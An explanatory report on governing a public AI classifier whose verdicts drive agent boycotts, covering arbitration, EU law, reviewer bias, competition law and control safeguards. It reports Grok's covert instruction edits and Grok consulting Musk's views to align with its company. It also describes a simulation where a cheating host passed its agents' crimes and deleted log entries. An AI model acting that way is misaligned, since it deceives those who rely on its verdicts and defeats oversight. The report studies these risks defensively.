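Parties using the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator submit their claims and evidence, and the model summarises them. The parties check the summaries and can correct them. The model then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. The parties see neither the analysis nor the draft. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human arbitrator responsible for catching the model's errors.

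The organisation reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Neither account includes how often arbitrators change the draft, which would help show whether their review makes a difference. US law is also unsettled on how much of the work a machine may do. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) describes new legal questions under a federal arbitration law about a century old.

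The retailers' association could copy the step in which the parties correct the summaries, because it catches factual mistakes before anyone reasons from them. The association should not copy the practice of keeping the draft secret, because a retailer that can read the classifier's reasons can tell the reviewer exactly where they are wrong.

### Records and jurors for agents' disputes

A reviewer also needs to know which terms the parties accepted, but agents may leave no emails or signed copies. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, dated 24 June 2026, presents an open standard for recording those terms. The association runs the standard with the company Integra Ledger, and the founding contributors include Google, IBM and Circle.

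The protocol uses a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that a program computes from a text and that changes if anyone alters a single word. Before buying, an agent retrieves the terms and checks that their fingerprint matches the one the seller quoted. If the agent goes ahead, the fingerprint is stored with the payment and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side can recompute its copy's fingerprint and compare it with the stored one. The terms can also specify the governing law and a dispute procedure.

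The protocol does not dictate terms, block transactions or make an agreement enforceable. The retailer could use it to prove which version of the association's rules a contract referred to, but not why the agent dropped the supplier. It might be more useful to the trading partners, who could use it to prove that their contracts with the retailer allowed them to suspend trade after a "forbidden" verdict. Without such a term, a partner that suddenly stops deliveries may be breaking its contract.

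Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, has outlined a system for settling payment disputes over AI agents' work. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026) reports on an October interview with Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire. When somebody disputes an agent's work, AI jurors or arbitrators would assess the work alongside human arbitrators and decide whether to release the payment. Allaire also mentioned staking, in which participants put up money they can lose. He did not describe the system as live, and the report does not explain how the human and AI arbitrators would divide their duties.

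Deciding before the money moves makes mistakes easier to correct because nobody has to recover a payment, though lost trade is harder to restore.

### Rights under EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, present their view and contest the decision.

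Since 2023, it has been harder for the operator of a public classifier to argue that only the trading partners make a decision, when they choose whether to boycott. That year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) also take a broad view of what counts as a "decision". They do not rule out that even a platform's automated choice of which posts to show someone could be one, notably if the consequences can be serious.

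The GDPR protects people, not companies, so the retailer could not invoke Article 22. A self-employed supplier might be able to if a verdict cost them most of their income.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a person whom a decision significantly affects the right to ask whoever used the AI system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only decisions based on certain high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes helping courts apply the law to facts, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. A model that drafts binding arbitration awards fits this description better than a classifier whose verdicts bind nobody, but a model that an appeals body used to reach binding decisions could also fit.

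Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 and the rules for these high-risk uses were both due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone the high-risk rules for listed uses to 2 December 2027. It is unclear how Article 86 applies before then, because the right depends on the high-risk category. An association that gives reasons and offers human review from the start would have less to change when the rules apply.

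### Whether reviewers correct the machine

Human review accomplishes little if the reviewer defers to the model. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

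Reviewers of appeals may be less deferential, because a party is telling them that the verdict is wrong and why. Under those conditions, reviewers at the settlement bodies overturn decisions at a high rate. But the reviewers in Dublin work for an independent organisation and judge a platform's decision under the platform's published rules. An operator's own employee who sees that 19 of 20 runs agreed might be more deferential, like the radiologists.

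The operator can have reviewers read the file and both parties' arguments, and record their own answer, before they see the verdict, so that a mistaken verdict can't influence their first answer. Reviewers can then compare their answer with the verdict and explain any difference. This takes longer than checking a draft.

Reversal rates alone can't show whether reviewers are deferring to the classifier. Suppose 20% of appealed verdicts are wrong, and reviewers catch 45% of those and never overturn a correct one. They will overturn 9% of appealed verdicts, which makes the classifier look more accurate than it is. To measure what reviewers miss, the operator can mix cases with known wrong verdicts into the queue. If reviewers catch 45 out of 100 such cases, their true catch rate is probably between 35% and 55%. The operator should include known correct verdicts too, so reviewers can't do well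 by overturning everything.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose the classifier gives 100,000 verdicts a day, the parties appeal 2% of them, and each appeal takes ten minutes to review. The 2,000 appeals then take about 333 hours a day. If each reviewer can do six hours of careful reading a day, the operator needs 56 reviewers. At $40 an hour, the review would cost about $13,300 a day, while running all 100,000 cases through the classifier would cost about $4,000 at the earlier estimate of four cents each.

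Ten minutes is enough only for a short file with few disputed facts. At half an hour per appeal, the operator would need 167 reviewers. If reviewers can finish only 1,800 of the 2,000 appeals that arrive each day, the backlog will reach 18,000 after 90 days, and a new appeal will wait ten days. Demand can also rise quickly. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025.

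A more accurate classifier reduces reviewers' workload more than faster reading does. At the rates in the earlier example of automatic screening, the classifier would wrongly flag 2,970 of 100,000 acts. If every affected company appealed, reviewing those appeals alone would take 495 hours. Lowering the false alarm rate from 3% to 0.1% would reduce that to under 17 hours.

The operator can also settle some appeals before a person reads them. At User Rights, platforms reversed their decisions early in 35.8% of completed cases, after receiving the user's explanation. If rerunning the case with new evidence settled the same share of the 2,000 appeals, daily review time would fall from 333 hours to 214. But the other party must be able to challenge the new evidence, because otherwise the easiest way to win an appeal would be to forge a log.

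### Boycotts that start before the appeal

Agents acting for a retailer's trading partners could cancel their orders within seconds of a "forbidden" verdict, whereas Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to issue a decision. At that pace, the retailer could lose most of its business before winning its appeal.

Suppose a full boycott costs the retailer $10,000 a day and an appeal takes 30 days. The association could choose among three approaches.

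| Until the appeal ends | If the verdict was wrong, the retailer loses | If the verdict was right, the retailer avoids losing |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict is provisional and nobody acts on it | $0 | $300,000 |
| Partners suspend a fifth of their trade | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| Partners stop all trade, and a fund repays losses after a successful appeal | $300,000, repaid later | $0 |

A provisional verdict protects innocent companies best, but it weakens deterrence by delaying punishment. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, with the numbers used earlier, a seller saves 55 by cheating once and loses 81 in a joint boycott one period later. Each further period of delay multiplies that loss by 0.9. After three extra periods the loss falls to 59, which still deters cheating, but after four it falls to 53, which does not. A seller that could keep cheating during the appeal would be even harder to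 deter.

Delay also gives guilty retailers a reason to appeal. In the example, even a hopeless appeal is worth $300,000 to the retailer. The association could require a deposit that the retailer forfeits if it loses, or refuse to suspend the verdict unless the appeal includes new evidence or identifies a specific error.

Graded sanctions reduce the loss on both sides. Partners might first refuse new contracts but honour existing ones, and stop all trade only after the appeal. The operator would have to publish the current sanction level with each verdict so that all partners respond the same way.

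Compensating companies that win their appeals allows the penalty to remain immediate, but somebody has to pay for it. If the partners that joined the boycott had to pay, many would refuse to join, because even a little extra risk can make joining unprofitable, as the example with ten enforcers showed. A fund that all members pay into avoids this problem. With 100 successful appeals a year and average losses of $50,000, a fund with 2,000 members would need $2,500 a year from each. Compensation might still come too late for a small company that had run out of cash or permanently lost its customers.

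Shortening the appeal reduces the harm from each of these choices. Much of the delay in the EU system comes from waiting for platforms to send content, but the association's frozen file already contains most of the evidence. If reviewers decided within three days, an immediate boycott would cost a wrongly accused retailer $30,000 instead of $300,000. The association could then make first verdicts provisional for three days in ordinary cases and allow immediate action only where waiting would cause serious harm, such as when an agent is still sending fraudulent orders.

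The result of a successful appeal must also reach the agents that carried out the boycott. If a partner's agent saved "forbidden" in its memory in March, it may keep refusing the retailer's orders long after the reversal. Agents should therefore check the current status of the case before each refusal and resume trading if the verdict has changed.

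## Deciding who controls the classifier

An appeal can correct an honest mistake, but it helps less against an operator that wants a particular result, because the operator may also choose the reviewers and keep the records they read. Control of a classifier consists of at least six powers, which different organisations can hold. Any one of these powers would let its holder protect the retailer without changing the wording of the rule against political pressure.

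| Power | How its holder could clear the retailer |
|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Publish a new example in which an agent may act on an official's labour complaint |
| Choosing and training the model | Switch to a model that reads "pressure" narrowly |
| Setting the instructions | Tell the model to presume that companies act for business reasons |
| Running the servers | Send the case to a weaker model, or leave a log entry out of the file |
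| Seeing the queries | Warn the retailer of a coming complaint, so that it can prepare its account |
| Switching the classifier off | Announce maintenance on the day of the verdict |

Instructions are the easiest of these to change, because they are ordinary text and editing them requires no new training. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, point out that several parties can edit a chatbot's instructions at any time without users seeing the change, and that most providers keep the text confidential.

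### What edits did to Grok

The best-documented evidence comes from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. On Musk's social network X, users reply to other people's posts to ask Grok whether a claim is true. *Asking Grok* (2026) analysed 169,137 such requests and the replies to them. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes users asking Grok to referee their arguments, so Grok already does part of a public classifier's job.

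In February 2025, according to Platformer, an edit briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee. In May, Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised edit that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit got around the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, tighten the review and monitor answers around the clock.

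*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Another new instruction told it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Days later Grok praised Hitler. xAI attributed this to other, outdated instructions, which a code update had brought back on 7 July. They were live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In xAI's statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), one of the lines told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison noticed that this line had never appeared in the published instructions, which xAI updated by hand, so publication had not shown outsiders the text that xAI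 blamed.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test that isolated the effect of xAI's instructions to Grok. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the instructions xAI had used on different dates. Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016 under the mid-May instructions, but named the left under those from 6 July. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right and about a third to the left, according to the Times article as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version for businesses, without these instructions, gave more neutral answers.

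The edits strongly affected Grok's answers, but many moved in the direction Musk did not want. Grok may also be unusually easy to steer. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a changed prompt could push other companies' models so far. But an operator could decide a close case with a much smaller shift. If the retailer's partners relied on press reports that the official had threatened other companies, an instruction to distrust the media could change the verdict.

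A model's judgments can change without any public notice. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked several models to rate the scientific credibility of a statement that stretched evolutionary theory to support ethnic nationalism. In October 2025, Grok 4's ratings on the website ranged from 10 to 92 out of 100, with an average of 33. Two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75. xAI had documented no change, and an audit of only the developer interface (API) would have missed it, because the average there stayed at 25. The early rounds were small and the study used only one disputed statement, but the shift is too large to be chance.

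### Developers and platforms

An AI developer would be the most capable operator because it understands its model best and can repair a fault quickly. But it would have a conflict of interest, since it would judge agents built on its own models and on its rivals', and customers would avoid models whose agents had a reputation for getting boycotted. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes researchers at Google DeepMind, itself a developer, who argue that AI judges "need to be provided by independent bodies".

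A model can favour its owner even if nobody tells it to. In July 2025, xAI acknowledged that when a user asked Grok 4 what it thought, it sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject "to align itself with the company". xAI then instructed it to rely on independent analysis instead. A classifier could likewise look up its developer's position on the retailer's case before judging it.

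A modest bias would be hard to prove. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 3% of permitted acts by the developer's own agents and 4% of those by rivals' agents. The rivals' customers would then receive 100 more wrong verdicts for every 10,000 permitted acts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an auditor would need about 5,300 acts from each group that people had already labelled as permitted.

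A platform, such as an online marketplace, has better evidence than a developer because it holds the orders and messages, and it can act on a verdict immediately. But it may compete with the companies it judges. Chaffer and colleagues warn that Amazon could use its customer data to build agents that favour its own products over those of small retailers. Agents with larger networks can also bargain for better terms, which attracts more customers. A retailer that distrusted the platform's verdicts might then have nowhere else to sell.

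### Trade associations and competition law

The retailers' association knows the trade, and its members have accepted the rule, but they compete with the retailer they would be judging. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes how medieval guild charters granted exclusive rights to a trade, which controlled who could enter it and how the resulting wealth was shared. A modern association could similarly use its verdicts to remove a cheaper competitor.

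Competition law addresses this danger. A company can usually choose its own trading partners, but an agreement among companies to exclude someone may be an illegal boycott. The US Supreme Court ruled on such an agreement in 1941. Dress manufacturers in the Fashion Originators' Guild had refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and the guild's own tribunals decided which dresses were copies. The Court held that the boycott was illegal and said it would have been illegal even if copying designs were against the law. The association's scheme is similar because competitors write a rule, a private tribunal finds a violation and suppliers cut off the offender.

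Later US decisions are less strict. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court declined to automatically condemn a purchasing cooperative for expelling a member. Automatic condemnation would have required proof that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its rivals needed to compete. The association's legal risk would therefore grow with its share of the trade, but a boycott deters nobody unless enough partners join. EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts some that bring benefits and pass a fair share of them on to consumers, if the restriction is indispensable and substantial competition remains.

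The association could reduce the risk by publishing verdicts as information and leaving each trading partner free to ignore them. It could also give suppliers and consumers seats on the body that writes the rules, and keep prices and market entry out of those rules. A court might still find evidence of an agreement if partners boycotted simultaneously and each expected the others to act on the verdict. A membership rule that required partners to boycott would make the agreement explicit.

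Government backing helps only if it involves real supervision. In 2015 the Supreme Court considered a North Carolina board, controlled by practising dentists, that had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The board was a state agency, but the Court refused to exempt it from competition law because the state did not actively supervise its decisions.

### States and regulatory markets

A state could run the classifier itself. It has authority over every company in its territory, can compel the retailer to hand over its logs, and answers to courts and, in a democracy, to voters. The main objection is that the rule in this case restrains public officials, so a government that set the model's instructions could clear companies that obeyed its own politicians. Foreign trading partners would also have little reason to trust it.

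Hadfield proposes that states build legal infrastructure, including registration, and leave much of the work to others. Developers of the most advanced models would disclose to the government, in confidence, how they had trained and tested them. AI agents would need a public registration so that others could find out whom to hold responsible or, if the law made agents legal persons, whom to sue. Commercial customers would have to check that a model is registered, and Hadfield suggests a similar duty for companies that deal with an agent. The government could then shut off a model or agent by suspending its registration, because these customers and companies would have to stop using or dealing with it.

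With registration, the retailer's partners could identify whose agent they were dealing with. Registration would also give legal force to what is now a voluntary boycott. If a "forbidden" verdict automatically cancelled the agent's registration, whoever controlled the classifier could shut a company's agent out of the market. A state would need stronger evidence and a hearing before cancelling a registration.

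Hadfield's other proposal, developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is a regulatory market. The government sets the outcomes and licenses private regulators, which compete for clients and work out how to achieve those outcomes. Every company the scheme covers has to hire one of these regulators. A regulator that fails to deliver the outcomes can lose its licence and, with it, all its clients. Hadfield argues that governments can check results even where they lack the expertise to design the method, and that competition would attract investment in better methods.

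The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers, is a familiar example of a similar arrangement. The SEC must approve its rules. But FINRA has no competitors, and Hadfield considers competition essential.

A government might license any operator whose classifier misses at most 20% of violations and wrongly flags at most 0.1% of permitted acts. Suppose one licensed operator misses 5% of violations and another misses 19%. A retailer that expects complaints will hire the one that misses 19%. Hadfield acknowledges that private regulators have a reason to please their clients, and relies on the threat of losing the licence to limit this. That threat enforces the minimum standard, but the companies being judged would still favour the more lenient operators among those that meet it. The retailer and a competitor could also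 receive opposite verdicts for the same conduct because they had hired different operators.

Operators could instead compete for the whole job. The government, or a body representing trading partners as well as retailers, would test all the candidates on the same hidden cases and appoint one for perhaps three years. This preserves a single answer on whether conduct is permitted. But the losing candidates would have to survive until the next contest, and the government might have to pay them to keep their systems ready.

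### Assemblies and distributed networks

A citizens' assembly like those in the Model Specification Institution is the strongest candidate to write the rules, because neither a developer nor the retailer's competitors would choose its members. But an assembly can't run servers or read every change to the instructions, so it would depend on technical staff, who could alter verdicts without asking its members.

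In a distributed network, no single organisation would hold the remaining powers. Chaffer and colleagues propose such a network in five layers. Agents have identities they cannot transfer or discard. Machine-readable rules constrain what they may do. Jurors settle disputes. Disclosure, insurance and competition policy discipline the market. An agent's records and verdicts carry over from one platform to another. A retailer could not escape a verdict by replacing its agent with a copy under a new name.

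For disputes, they draw on a three-tier scheme by Google DeepMind researchers. Automated overseers monitor agents, a second tier can pause a suspicious transaction, and human experts decide new or high-stakes cases. They also draw on the arbitration service Kleros. In an early test, Kleros offered a reward to anyone who could sneak a picture that clearly showed a cat onto a list of dog pictures. A man called Ricky got a picture of a white cat in snow onto the list and claimed the reward. Kleros replied that the picture was not clear enough, and the jurors agreed.

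Chaffer and colleagues present this as a standard gaining legitimacy through open challenge, although they consider the animal unmistakably a cat. The dispute also shows that distributing the decision does not remove the operator's interest in it, because Kleros was a party to a case in its own court. The five-layer design is still a proposal and has not been tested experimentally. Existing networks offer little to build on. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, checked OpenClaw, an open network of AI agents, for 64 functions that are necessary for a society according to a sociological theory, and found at most 19% of them.

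### When the host cheats

*Guardrails Between Agents*, the November 2026 simulation with the cheating central host, also tested an honest host. Agents from the three organisations shared a town where they could work, talk and vote. They could also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson, all of which the rules prohibited. In one arrangement, a single organisation hosted the town, blocked prohibited acts, kept the only log and judged complaints. In the other, each action was a digitally signed entry in a shared record and took effect only if every organisation except the acting agent's own had checked and accepted it. A complaint succeeded only if every organisation except the accused agent's own found the act in the record.

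| Five runs of each | Crimes committed | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Honest central host | 0 | None filed |
| Cheating central host | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, all honest | 0 | None filed |
| Shared record, one organisation cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

A central host was as safe as the shared record while it was honest, but when it cheated, it let its own agents' crimes through and deleted them from the log. Under the shared record, the cheating organisation approved its own agents' crimes in 79 cases, but the other two organisations refused every one.

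The researchers expected most of this, because the design never lets an organisation approve its own agents' acts. They were less sure how the agents would respond to a dishonest host. The honest organisations' agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the host had upheld none. No agent proposed expelling a member of the cheating organisation. People who rely on a classifier therefore can't assume their agents will notice a corrupt operator and leave.

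All the agents used the same Grok model, and each run lasted two simulated days. The one agent that committed the crimes had a profile that called for conflict. The researchers had designed the technology they were testing, and the agents could not attack the record itself. Only one organisation cheated, but it enforced the rules honestly against the others. Under the same approval rule, two organisations could together convict an agent of the third, and any one could paralyse the town by refusing everything.

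The record also covers only facts that a program can check, such as which tool an agent used, and not whether a message misleads its reader. In the retailer's case, a shared record could prove that all the organisations used the same letter, logs, rule and instructions. The verdict on whether the letter amounted to political pressure would still depend on the models and people judging it.

### Comparing the safeguards

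No safeguard covers all six powers.

| Safeguard | Main benefit | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone can rerun a case on the same model | The operator may secretly use another model |
| Published instructions | Outsiders can object to an edit | The published text may be incomplete |
| Outside audit | Auditors can inspect the servers and logs | The operator can change the system afterwards |
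| Separated powers | One organisation cannot change a verdict alone | Organisations can collude or block each other |
| Freedom to leave | A bad operator loses its users | Enforcers may end up with different verdicts |

The first two safeguards work much better together, because a trading partner with the model, the instructions and the frozen file can run the retailer's case itself and compare the result with the official one. A large discrepancy would suggest that the operator had used something else. xAI's manual updates left gaps, so the operator should publish the instructions automatically whenever they change. It should also attach a cryptographic fingerprint of the instructions to each verdict. The fingerprint can't prove which text the server used, so auditors still need access to the server.

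Hadfield explains why auditors need more than API access. An auditor who can only send prompts can't see what filters or extra training shape the answers, be sure which model receives each prompt, or easily tell whether the provider has changed the model since the audit. Auditors should therefore inspect the servers without notice and rerun a random sample of real cases. If an operator has altered 20 of 10,000 verdicts, a sample of 500 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. If the operator has altered only the retailer's verdict, the chance is 5%, so each party should also be able to demand an independent rerun of its own case.

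The association could separate the powers by letting an assembly that includes suppliers write the rules and approve the instructions. An outside testing body would choose the model, and three unrelated organisations would run it. Queries would stay encrypted until somebody filed a case. Two of the three organisations would have to agree to switch the classifier off, and earlier verdicts would remain in force while it was off. This would be slower and more expensive than using a single operator, and urgent repairs would need a separate procedure, such as a temporary edit that expires after 48 hours unless the assembly confirms it.

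Partners' freedom to move to a rival classifier puts pressure on everyone who holds power over the current one, but it conflicts with the reason for having a public classifier. Suppose a boycott needs eight of ten partners. It would survive the loss of one, so a single partner's threat to leave is too weak to discipline the operator. It would fail if three left, so any three partners who threaten to leave have a veto over the other seven. Hadfield also observes that private registration schemes bind only their own members, so rival schemes could divide the market.

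The partners can avoid this by leaving together. They could vote every two years on whether to keep the operator. Replacing it would take a two-thirds majority, and everyone would switch on a fixed date. The contract would have to require the operator to give its successor the rules, instructions, case files and past verdicts. Hadfield recommends similar data portability, so that companies can change regulators fairly easily. An individual retailer could still resign from the association, but the old classifier would continue to judge what the retailer's agent did before the resignation, so that the retailer couldn't avoid a verdict by resigning when the supplier complained.
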